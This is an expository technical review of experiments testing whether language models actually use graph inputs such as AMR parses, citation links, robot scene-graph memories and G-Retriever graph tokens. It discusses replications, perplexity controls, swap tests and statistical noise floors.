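Nguyen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The original code isn't public, so they followed the published description as closely as they could. They left out the logical fallacy task because Zhang and colleagues had generated its training data with unreleased prompts.

For each condition, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used five random seeds and trained models on all nine tasks together and on each task separately. They compared a model trained only on text with one trained on an equal mix of text and text with AMR. The table shows results for Llama trained on all the tasks together. Scores are F1, except that SPIDER uses exact match and WMT16 uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

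| Dataset | Zhang: text | Zhang: with structures | Nguyen: text | Nguyen: with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 76.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| WiC (word senses) | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| CoNLL2003 (names) | 75.8 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
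| SPIDER (database queries) | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| PubMed45 (events) | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| WMT16 (translation) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

The new text-only model and the new model with AMR each beat the old model with structures on seven of the nine datasets. The large gains in the earlier study disappeared because the text-only scores rose more than the scores with AMR. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a faulty experimental setup probably produced the earlier result. The low baselines make this likely, but nobody has identified the fault.

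Nguyen and colleagues compared text with text plus AMR across two models, two ways of training and nine datasets, and report significant differences in two of the 36 comparisons. Text alone did better for Qwen trained only on SNLI, while adding AMR helped Llama on SPIDER after training on all the tasks. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 36 comparisons.

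The published averages and standard deviations don't match these significance tests. Neither of those two differences is significant under an ordinary t-test on the published figures, but others are, including a 2.7-point gain from AMR for Qwen on SPIDER and a 1.1-point loss on AGNews, both after training on all the tasks. The broader conclusion still holds, since the significant differences are still few and go in both directions.

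Many of the scores are above 90, which leaves little room for improvement. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added four tasks with longer inputs, placing each graph directly after its sentence. The tasks were finding the participants in an event, summarising news, answering logic questions and judging deliberately difficult inference pairs. Across 16 comparisons, text alone scored higher in ten, AMR scored higher in three, and three were tied.

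They also tested whether the models had failed to learn the notation, by teaching some of them to write out the sentence for a given AMR before training them on the tasks. Llama reached a BLEU score of 46.0, close to the 47.4 of a leading specialised system, and still scored 43.9 after further training. These models could read AMR well but did not consistently benefit from it.

### Deleting the relations from the graph

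Nguyen and colleagues then tried to test directly whether a graph gives a model relations that it can't get from the sentence. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. The test had four steps:

1. Take a sentence from PAWS and its AMR.
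2. Have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, describe each main branch of the graph in a short English sentence.
3. Measure how surprising these descriptions are to Llama or Qwen after it reads the original sentence.
4. Measure again after it reads the sentence and the AMR.

If the AMR provides relations the model had missed, the model's perplexity on the descriptions should fall substantially. For Llama without fine-tuning, average perplexity over 178 sentences fell from 4.42 to 3.64.

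The control used the same graphs with every relation deleted. The model received only the sentence and a list of the graph's concepts, such as "season, ordinal-entity, 30, league". Perplexity still fell to 3.72, so the list alone produced 90% of the improvement.

| Model | Sentence only | With full AMR | With concepts only | Share of the improvement from concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 | 90% |
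| Llama, fine-tuned on text | 3.58 | 3.06 | 3.16 | 81% |
| Llama, fine-tuned with AMR | 3.66 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 79% |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 | 114% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on text | 5.10 | 4.47 | 4.55 | 87% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned with AMR | 5.07 | 4.29 | 4.37 | 90% |

Given the control, most of the fall from 4.42 to 3.64 must have a cause other than AMR helping Llama understand relations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that formal notation might lead a model to predict short, factual statements. That doesn't fit the control well, because a comma-separated list of words has hardly any formal notation. Vocabulary is a more likely cause. The descriptions come from the graph and reuse its concepts, so a list of those concepts helps the model predict which words will appear.

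The control also keeps some of the graph's structure. In the published example, the list follows the order of the graph, so "ordinal-entity" comes just before its value, 30. A model could guess some relations from this order, and the test would then understate what the relations contribute. Shuffling the list would fix this. The relations may add a little, since the full AMR gave slightly lower perplexity than the list in six of the eight models tested, including two that had first learned to turn AMR into text.

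Parser errors, by contrast, would make AMR look more informative than it is. If a parser attaches a verb to the wrong person, the description repeats the mistake, and the AMR helps the model predict that mistake. Even with this advantage, the relations added very little.

### What the null result leaves open

The null result is strong evidence against large, general gains from adding AMR to models of this size, but weaker evidence against small or specialised gains. With five seeds per condition and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, two averages have to differ by about 1.9 points for the difference to be statistically significant. When Llama was trained on all the tasks, its PubMed45 scores varied so much that the difference would need to be about nine points.

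SPIDER is the best candidate for a real gain from AMR. AMR raised GPT-4's score slightly in Jin and colleagues' prompts. When models were trained on all the tasks, AMR also raised the scores of both 8-billion-parameter models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which gained 2.4 points in a single run. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained the same three models on SPIDER alone, all three did slightly worse with AMR.

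The experiments also provide little evidence about relations in particular, because most of the tasks don't isolate them. A model can usually classify the sentiment of a film review without identifying who did what to whom. HANS isolates such relations, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't use it. As in the entailment experiment, a retraining gain of zero doesn't show that the combined models made no use of their graphs.

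### Graphs that contain facts the text lacks

An AMR is redundant with its sentence because the sentence determines it. Other graphs are complementary because they contain facts that the text doesn't. In a citation network such as Cora, each node is a scientific paper with its text, each link is a citation, and the task is to identify each paper's field. A paper's title doesn't show which other papers cite that paper, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit what the links can add to the text.

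Researchers call these networks text-attributed graphs. Two studies from 2025 reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether language models benefit from their links. Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, find little or no benefit. (Haotian Xu, its first author, is not the Xu who introduced usable information.) They trained adapters to feed networks into Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and compared three inputs:

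- the node's own text
- its text and that of randomly sampled neighbours, in no particular order
- its text and that of its neighbours, arranged as a tree, with numbers marking each one's position

| Accuracy (%) | Own text | With unordered neighbours | With neighbours in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 85.42 | 88.56 | 88.07 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 77.74 | 80.20 | 80.31 |
| Pubmed (papers) | 94.84 | 94.80 | 92.56 |
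| School (web pages) | 91.13 | 82.02 | 66.43 |
| Roman Empire (Wikipedia text) | 62.24 | 59.70 | 48.56 |
| Amazon Ratings (products) | 40.38 | 41.67 | 40.97 |
| Average | 75.29 | 74.49 | 69.48 |

The averages are lower with links only because of School and Roman Empire. Over the other four datasets, the averages are 74.6% for the node's own text, 76.3% with unordered neighbours and 75.5% with the tree. Xu and colleagues describe the unordered neighbours as free of structure, yet the links determine which nodes count as neighbours. Comparing unordered neighbours with the tree therefore tests whether the arrangement of the neighbours matters. The value of the links themselves is the difference between using the node's own text and adding unordered neighbours, which is about three points on Cora.

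The model still received the node's own text, so the 25-point loss on School can't mean that the links removed information. The model would have scored about 91% if it had ignored the neighbours, but it didn't learn to do so in training. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with adapters. Those that pass information along the links averaged 67% to 68%, while one that ignores the links averaged 76%. School and Roman Empire again accounted for most of the gap.

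In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts*, Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's o4-mini, without fine-tuning, with either a node's own text or that text plus its neighbours' text. They found clear benefits from adding the neighbours' text. Both studies tested five of the same networks.

| Network | Xu: own text | Xu: with neighbours | Gain | Finkelshtein: own text | Finkelshtein: with neighbours | Gain |
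|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.4 | 88.6 | 3.1 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 17.8 |
| Citeseer | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.5 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 0.1 |
| Pubmed | 94.8 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 2.1 |
| arXiv | 74.5 | 75.4 | 1.0 | 68.1 | 73.8 | 5.7 |
| Products | 80.1 | 83.9 | 3.8 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 12.2 |

On these networks, the studies disagree more about how much neighbours help than about whether they help. One reason is that the models start with different information: fine-tuning on Cora teaches a model how that dataset divides up its fields, while o4-mini had only a title and a list of categories. As with AMR, adding neighbours tends to help more when the text-only score is low.

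The other likely reason is that Finkelshtein and colleagues included the neighbours' known labels in their prompts. On Cora, linked papers usually belong to the same field, so those labels are a strong clue. A simple method that spreads known labels along the links without reading any text scored 76.6% there, 12 points more than o4-mini got from the title alone. On Citeseer, where papers have far fewer links, the same method scored only 37.3%, and neighbours added almost nothing to o4-mini's score. Accuracy also fell quickly when Finkelshtein and colleagues removed labels from the prompts, which supports this explanation.

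Labels may also explain the sharper disagreement about networks where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. Neighbours lowered the scores on School and Roman Empire, but in Finkelshtein and colleagues' tests on four university websites, they raised accuracy by 18.2, 4.0 and 1.6 points on three and made almost no difference on the fourth. On the website with the 18.2-point gain, spreading labels along the links scored 78.9%, better than any method that used a language model. Neighbours with different labels can still be informative if the differences follow a pattern.

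Complementary inputs can also overlap, because papers tend to cite others on the same subject. Finkelshtein and colleagues measured this overlap by deleting varying amounts of the links, known labels and text. In one version of the task, o4-mini wrote short programs to search a table of the whole network. Deleting the links barely affected its accuracy as long as either the text or the labels remained, and links became important only when the text was shortened. A test that removed only the links would have suggested that the model did not use them.

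## Swap tests: giving a model another example's graph or text

A swap test replaces one of a trained model's inputs with the same kind of input from another example and counts the answers that change. For example, the model might receive its usual question and text with a graph from a different question. The test requires no retraining, so its results describe the original model, unlike those of a partial-input baseline, which trains a separate model on only some of the inputs.

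### Why researchers swap an input instead of deleting it

Unlike a deletion, a swap leaves a real graph in the usual notation in the graph field. It removes only the graph's connection to the rest of the example.

Researchers who study the internal parts of networks face the same choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing a part's output with its value on another example or its average over many examples. Either replacement removes the information that varies between examples and keeps what they have in common, while replacing the output with zeros removes both kinds of information. Averages can still go wrong when prompts differ in length. In one of Li and Janson's datasets, only the longest prompt reaches the final position, so the "average" there is that prompt's own value.

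In the invented example, swapping the graph changes none of Model A's answers, because A reads only the text. Model B reads only the graph, and a random graph points to the other answer half the time, so B changes 50 of its 100 answers. Of those, 45 go from right to wrong and five go from wrong to right, which lowers B's accuracy by 40 points. It helps to report both the number of changed answers and the loss of accuracy, since they can differ.

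A swapped example can still be unfamiliar to a model, even if its text and graph each look normal. If a parser made each training graph from the sentence paired with it, the text and graph nearly always agreed in training. A swap makes them disagree, and the model might react to the conflict itself.

An early general version of the test comes from Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*. They shuffle one input among the test examples, average over five shuffles, and compute:

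```
perceptual score  =  (accuracy with own input − accuracy with swapped input) / Z
```

Gat and colleagues set Z to 1 minus the accuracy of always choosing the most common label when comparing tasks, and to the model's own accuracy when comparing models on one task. Model B would score 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on the first scale and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 on the second. The score is negative if the model does better with the wrong input. Gat and colleagues found that among the picture question-answering models of the time, newer and more accurate ones tended to depend less on the picture.

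### Swapping with the same label or a different one

A random partner will sometimes have the same label as the original example, and the swap may then have no effect even on a model that relies entirely on the swapped input. In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) therefore separated swaps with same-label partners from swaps with different-label partners. One of their models classified tweets with pictures as positive, negative or neutral with 95% accuracy. The table shows how much accuracy it lost when they swapped the text, as a percentage of its original accuracy. It also shows the loss for two models trained on SNLI when they swapped the hypothesis.

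| Model | Same-label partner | Different-label partner | Random partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, text swapped | 0% | 97% | 65% |
| SNLI, sentences joined at the start | 42% | 69% | 60% |
| SNLI, sentences joined at the end | 7% | 61% | 52% |

Replacing a tweet's text with text from a tweet with a different label lowers the first model's accuracy from 95% to about 2.5%, far below chance, because the model bases its predictions on the new text. Its accuracy doesn't fall when the new text comes from a tweet with the same label, so a test using only same-label swaps would have suggested that the model ignores the text.

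The SNLI models show that same-label swaps can be useful. A model that compares the two sentences should often fail when the hypothesis comes from an unrelated pair, whatever that pair's label. The first SNLI model does, losing 42%. The second processes the sentences separately and combines them only at the end, and it loses just 7%, so it seems to have learned mostly the clues in the hypothesis. Its accuracy was 69.8%, little better than the 66.3% of a hypothesis-only model. (Its figure for random partners looks wrong. A random partner has the same label about a third of the time, so the other two figures imply a loss of about 43%.)

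### A robot's memory as text and as a graph

In *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a swap test on a model that received the same facts as text and as a graph. In their simulation, a robot walks through two to seven rooms of a house and then answers four multiple-choice questions about the trip. Some are route questions about when it saw things, such as whether a sink came before a houseplant. The rest, called set questions, are about what was where. The test has 200 trips and 800 questions, and random guessing would score 33%.

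A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, describes each camera frame, and a program merges the descriptions into one graph per trip. Each graph lists the rooms in the order of the visit and the kinds of object in each, with the first and last frame in which the robot saw them. The graphs contain only about half of the visible kinds of object, but they have the right number of rooms for 199 of the 200 trips. The model gets a blank picture when it answers, so every fact about the trip has to come from the graph.

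Garg and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each with a different form of the memory. The text version lists the graph's contents in the prompt, and the graph version passes them through a graph encoder. The standard way to feed the encoder's output to the model is to average all the nodes into a single list of numbers at the input and give the model access to the separate nodes only after its last layer. The alternative gives each node its own position in the prompt, like a word.

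| Memory | All questions | Route questions | Set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 54.8% | 70.5% |
| Text | 75.9% | 84.9% | 70.7% |
| Graph, standard delivery | 65.9% | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| Graph, one place per node | 67.1% | 63.1% | 69.4% |
| Text and graph, one place per node | 76.9% | 86.3% | 71.5% |

(All are averages over two seeds except the standard graph model, which has one.)

The model without a memory is a partial-input baseline. It gets 70.5% of the set questions right from the question and the options alone, and no form of memory in the table improves on that by much. Route questions are therefore more useful for comparing the forms of memory. On these, text adds 30 points and the graph with one place per node adds eight.

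A model trained on both the graph and the text scores one point higher than a model trained on the text alone. That gain could easily be chance, and it doesn't show whether the combined model uses the graph. To find out, Garg and colleagues replaced each trip's graph or text with one from another trip.

| Correct answers out of 800 | Own memory | Another trip's graph | Another trip's text | Both from another trip |
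|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 524 | 507 | | |
| Text and graph | 613 | 611 | 482 | 483 |

Giving the combined model the wrong graph barely affects its answers. Seven go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, which lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point. The wrong text turns 167 right answers wrong and 36 wrong answers right, which lowers accuracy by 16.4 points. Halfway through training, the wrong text lowered accuracy by only 12 points, and the wrong graph by the same quarter of a point. The model came to rely more on its text as training went on, and the swaps showed no sign at either stage that it relied on the graph.

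The graph-only model's results show that the graph was usable in this form. With another trip's graph, the model loses 50 correct answers and gains 33, so accuracy falls by 2.1 points overall and by 6.5 points on route questions. The whole net loss comes from questions about how many rooms the robot visited, where accuracy falls from 66.4% to 47.4%. The model loses 22 correct answers on these questions, while it gains five on the others combined. It has apparently learned to get the number of rooms from the graph, but not the order in which the robot saw particular objects, although the graph contains that too.

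### Paired tests

Out of 800 questions, a difference of 2 correct answers looks negligible and a difference of 131 looks large, but a difference of 17 is harder to judge. The standard error of a difference can be estimated more precisely by taking into account that both scores come from the same questions. The combined model, which scored 613 and 611, was right in both conditions or wrong in both on 788 questions. Those questions add no uncertainty to the difference, so only the 12 that changed count, and the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. If the scores had come from two separate sets of 800 questions, it would be about 2.1 points.

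McNemar's test uses the same idea. It excludes questions with the same result in both conditions and checks whether the remaining changes are more lopsided than chance would explain. If the swap had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely in either direction. The first three rows below show results from the exact version of the test on Garg and colleagues' counts.

| Comparison | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p |
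|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, wrong text | 167 | 36 | below 0.000001 |
| Graph-only model, wrong graph | 50 | 33 | about 0.08 |
| Combined model, wrong graph | 7 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Graph-only model, same input run twice | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |

McNemar's test treats the questions as independent, but four questions share each trip's memory, so a bad graph can affect several at once. Garg and colleagues instead used a bootstrap. They drew 200 trips at random from the 200 in the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference in accuracy. They did this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

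When given a wrong graph, the graph-only model loses points on route questions, with an interval of 1.8 to 11.3 points, so it probably depends on the graph, but how much is uncertain. The combined model's loss over all questions is not significant, and its interval of −0.6 to 1.1 points makes a net loss of two points or more unlikely. However, the trips come from only 53 houses, and Garg and colleagues point out that the intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about new houses.

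### The noise floor

The last row of the table comes from evaluating the graph-only model twice with identical weights and inputs, which changed 12 answers. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors probably differed slightly between runs and changed some close decisions. Repeating the evaluation of the combined model changed nine answers. These counts are the noise floor, and a swap's effect is meaningful only if it exceeds them. Swapping the graph changed 12 of the combined model's answers, close to its floor of nine, while swapping the text changed 203.

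McNemar's test can show that one run did worse than another, but not that a swap was the cause. When the graph-only model was rerun on identical inputs, 10 of its 12 changed answers went from right to wrong, which is significant at the 5% level. Garg and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring the original and swapped inputs in the same session. They ran each model only twice on identical inputs, so the floor is a rough estimate.

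The floor can be much higher for models that write out their answers. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) reran a model on 1,628 questions from WebQSP, a test of factual questions about a large knowledge graph. The wording changed in 63.2% of the answers. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and every later word depends on it. Most of the changes didn't affect whether the answer was right, and the score moved by 1.04 points. Garg and colleagues' model only had to pick an option letter, and that choice is much more stable than the wording of a written answer.

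Di Francesco and colleagues also swapped tokens that were practically identical, differing by at most 0.0003. The swap should have had no effect, but the score fell by 1.72 points (p = 0.015). They therefore count an effect only if it is larger than two points and significant at 5%. The size requirement matters even more because they report several hundred p-values without adjusting for the number of tests.

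### Nearly identical graph tokens in G-Retriever

Di Francesco and colleagues studied G-Retriever, a 2024 system that gives a language model the same graph in two forms. The prompt contains a graph token, which is a list of numbers that takes the place of one word, followed by the graph written out as text. To make the token, a graph encoder computes a list of numbers for each node and averages these lists. A small network called a projector then converts the average into the format the language model uses for words. Training changes the encoder and projector but not the language model, Llama-2-7B.

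The token hardly differs from graph to graph, though it should. Across questions in three datasets, the average cosine similarity between tokens was 0.993 to 0.997, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The part specific to each question was only 5% to 9% as large as the part all the tokens shared. Di Francesco and colleagues call this token collapse.

The encoder isn't the main culprit, because its averages had similarities of only 0.59 to 0.68 before they reached the projector. The projector passes its numbers through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Near zero, it is roughly:

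```
sigmoid(x)  ≈  1/2 + x/4
```

For small inputs, a sigmoid outputs roughly one half plus a quarter of the input. The half is the same for every graph, and only the smaller part depends on the graph, so the tokens for different graphs come out very similar. Even an untrained projector, given random inputs of moderate size, produced tokens with a similarity of 0.99. The sigmoid can't be the whole explanation, though, because a later system that used a different function, centred on zero, had the same problem. Training also puts little pressure on the system to keep the tokens distinct when the written graph already contains the answer.

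Small differences between similar tokens could still affect the answers, so Di Francesco and colleagues replaced the tokens in several ways. The task in ExplaGraphs is to determine whether one argument supports or counters another, and the questions in SceneGraphs are about the objects in a picture.

| Score (%) | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own graph token | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
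| Average token from training | 85.38 | 81.00 | 68.49 |
| Another question's token | 84.30 | 80.15 | 69.41 |
| Token recomputed from another graph | 84.48 | 80.25 | 69.78 |
| All zeros | 3.61 | 11.30 | 10.69 |
| Own graph token, written graph deleted | 66.43 | 30.20 | 41.34 |
| Separate model trained with a constant token | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |

The results with a zeroed token make G-Retriever a real counterpart of Model A. Zeroing the token lowers the score by 60 to 82 points, while using a token from another graph lowers it by about one point or less. The model needs something in that position but hardly uses what it contains. On ExplaGraphs, always choosing the more common answer would score 58.8%, so the score of 3.61% with a zeroed token suggests that the model mostly stopped giving either of the two permitted answers. Shrinking the token to the size of an ordinary word's embedding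 while keeping its direction leaves the graph's content intact, but it lowered the ExplaGraphs score just as much.

Deleting the written graph lowers scores by 19, 51 and 29 points. These drops aren't fairly comparable with the one-point drop from swapping the graph token, because G-Retriever never trained without the written graph, and part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input. Swapping the written graph for another example's would have been closer to Garg and colleagues' text swap, but Di Francesco and colleagues didn't test this.

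The last row gives stronger evidence that the text is what matters. The model in that row has no graph encoder. Instead, it uses one learned token, the same for every example, which passes through the same kind of projector. It therefore gets the graph only as text, yet it does at least as well as G-Retriever on all three datasets.

G-Retriever's developers had concluded that the graph encoder and the written graph complement each other, partly by comparing G-Retriever with a learned prompt that, like the constant token, contained no graph information. In Di Francesco and colleagues' tests, that prompt scored 11 to 25 points below G-Retriever, but it had only about 41,000 trainable parameters, compared with more than 10 million for the constant token and its projector. The weak baseline made the graph encoder look useful, a problem that also arose with the poorly trained text-only models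 in the AMR studies.

Di Francesco and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which is much more stable between reruns. On WebQSP, swapping in another graph's token lowered the probability of each word or word piece in the correct answer by about 2% on average. This effect is clearly above the noise but too small to change many answers.

### Decodable, masked and used information

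Di Francesco and colleagues built a version of the system with distinct graph tokens to see what would happen without the collapse. They first trained the graph encoder on its own to match each graph with its answer or its written form, then froze it. They also added a separate constant token so that the graph token no longer had to serve both purposes. With Llama-2, the similarity between graph tokens fell to between 0.10 and 0.14.

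Distinct tokens can contain information about the graph that the language model never uses. Di Francesco and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Decodable:** a simple program can recover information about the graph from the token, but changing the graph doesn't change the model's answers.
- **Masked:** changing the graph affects the answers only after the written graph is gone.
- **Used:** changing the graph affects the answers even with the written graph present.

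To test whether information is decodable, they trained a linear model to predict a numerical summary of each written graph from its token. They then ranked every candidate graph by its fit to the prediction. The table gives the median rank of the correct graph, where lower is better, and the rank expected from a token with no information. The next two columns give the change in score when the token came from another graph.

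| Model with distinct tokens | Rank of correct graph | Rank with no information | Change, text present | Change, text deleted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs | 41 | 139 | −1.44 | −0.54 | Decodable |
| SceneGraphs, encoder trained without the question | 185 | 500 | −0.25 | −3.30 | Masked |
| WebQSP | 315 | 407 | −1.97 | −2.27 | Masked |
| SceneGraphs | 427 | 500 | −5.30 | −3.10 | Used |

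The ranking of the tokens by how much they reveal about their graphs is almost the reverse of their ranking by effect on the answers. The ExplaGraphs tokens reveal the most and have no clear effect, while the SceneGraphs tokens in the last row reveal the least and have the largest effect. A linear model can miss information that a language model can use, so a low rank for what the tokens reveal doesn't prove that the information is absent.

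Garg and colleagues' experiment is an even clearer example of information that is present but unused. With the standard delivery, a linear model could tell from the graph encoder's output which of two objects the robot had seen first. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the full model's gain from that graph was within the noise. With an untrained encoder, the linear model scored 0.86, so information can be decodable simply because the encoder did not destroy it.

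Masking is a particular problem for swap tests because a swap can miss a model's ability to use an input. For example, another invented model, D, computes 2t + g. When the text and graph disagree, the answer always follows the text, so swapping the graph never changes it. But without text, the answer depends on the graph alone, and the model scores 90%.

Garg and colleagues' swaps can't rule out a model like D. Their combined model got 482 answers right with the wrong text and the right graph, and 483 with both wrong, so the right graph didn't help when the text was wrong. Model D would show the same pattern. The result does show that this model doesn't need the graph when its prompt includes text.

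Di Francesco and colleagues test for masking by deleting the text and comparing the right graph with a wrong one. The text is missing in both conditions, so the model's unfamiliarity with such input can't by itself explain a difference between them. The clearest example is SceneGraphs, where the effect grows from −0.25 to −3.30 when the question is removed. The evidence for masking in WebQSP is much weaker, because the effect is nearly the same with the text (−1.97 points, p = 0.052) as without it (−2.27 points, p = 0.037), and the label "masked" depends on the two p-values falling on either side of 0.05.

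### When the wrong input misleads the model

Swapping in another example's input can lower a model's score by more than the right input raised it. Garg and colleagues' combined model answered 613 questions correctly with the right trip's text and 482 with another trip's text, while the model trained without any memory answered 514 correctly. The swap therefore lost 131 correct answers, 32 more than the combined model's original lead of 99. On route questions, the combined model with swapped text scored 11 points lower than the model without a memory, presumably because it confidently answered about the wrong trip.

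Comparing a swap with an average token can show the same thing. In the SceneGraphs model with distinct tokens, using another graph's token lowered the score by 5.30 points, while the average token lowered it by only 1.40, which could be chance. A WebQSP model shows this more clearly. It scored 69.84% with its own tokens and 69.78% with the average token, but another graph's token lowered the score by 2.33 points. The token's content therefore affects this model's answers, but having the right token gives no measurable benefit over the average one.

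A model can rely more on graphs and still be less accurate. The SceneGraphs model that lost 5.30 points when given another graph's token scored 72.50% with the correct one. The original G-Retriever, which hardly used the content of its tokens, scored almost nine points higher.

### Using the right graph without using its relations

A swap tests whether a model uses the pairing between a question and its graph, but the model may use that pairing crudely. Garg and colleagues' graph-only model, for example, may only count the rooms in the graph. The counterfactual attentiveness test has the same limitation, because an entailment model that relies on overlap between the premise and hypothesis could also react strongly when one of them is replaced at random.

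Changing part of a graph reveals more than replacing all of it. In the SceneGraphs model with distinct tokens, Di Francesco and colleagues replaced the node descriptions with ones from other graphs and kept the connections. The score fell by 5.10 points, nearly as much as with a whole new graph. When they kept the nodes and rewired the connections at random, it fell by only 1.05 points, which could be chance. The model seems to use the graph mainly as a list of the things in the picture rather than to find out how they relate.

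Researchers also need to know what information the swapped part contains. The encoder in the new system receives both the question and the graph, so its token can contain information about either. In one SceneGraphs version, Di Francesco and colleagues removed the node descriptions from training and testing. Swapping the whole token then lowered the score by 9.60 points, but recomputing it from another graph and the original question changed the score by only +0.35. The model was using the token's information about the question, though the whole-token swap alone would have suggested that it relied strongly on the graph.

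### How much results depend on partners and seeds

The result of a swap test can depend on how the examples are paired. Di Francesco and colleagues tried three random pairings for some models with distinct tokens. Swapping tokens lowered scores by 3.40, 4.65 and 4.65 points on SceneGraphs, and by 2.15, 2.15 and 3.44 points on WebQSP. Scores fell with every pairing, but the size of the drop varied by more than a point on each dataset.

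When an effect is weak, the conclusion may depend on which examples are paired. The encoder in the original G-Retriever doesn't receive the question, so swapping in another example's graph token and recomputing the token from another graph differ only in the pairing. With Qwen2.5-3B as the language model, swapping lowered the ExplaGraphs score by 2.17 points, which wasn't significant, and recomputing lowered it by 4.51, which was. Di Francesco and colleagues classify this model as using its graph tokens, even though the tokens are nearly identical, but more pairings are needed to be sure.

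Training seeds can matter even more. Di Francesco and colleagues trained one WebQSP version three times from different starting weights. Swapping tokens lowered performance by 3.19 points in the first model, 1.04 in the second and 0.12 in the third, so the first model clearly depended on its tokens, while the third showed no detectable dependence. Garg and colleagues ran their swaps on one seed with one pairing. Their text result is large enough to hold despite considerable variation, but the graph-only result might not be. Another seed might also produce a combined model that does use its graph.

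### A swap test for the entailment model

Min and colleagues' combined model had a mismatch loss of 31 points without its graphs. A swap test would show how much the model relies on the graphs when they are present. Each test pair would keep its sentences and receive the two graphs of another pair. Both graphs need to come from the same pair, because graphs from different pairs would nearly always look unrelated.

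The new graphs should come from a pair with a different label, as in Hu and colleagues' test with tweets. Researchers could then count how many answers switch to the new graphs' label, keep the sentences' label or do neither, much as the cue-conflict test does with shape and texture. If nearly every answer stayed the same, the likely cause of the 31-point loss would be the missing format rather than the graphs' content. If many answers switched to the new label, the model would be using the graphs' content. Testing whether it uses who did what to whom would require a replacement graph with the same concepts but the roles exchanged, such as a graph of "The scientist advised the judge" in place of one of "The judge advised the scientist".
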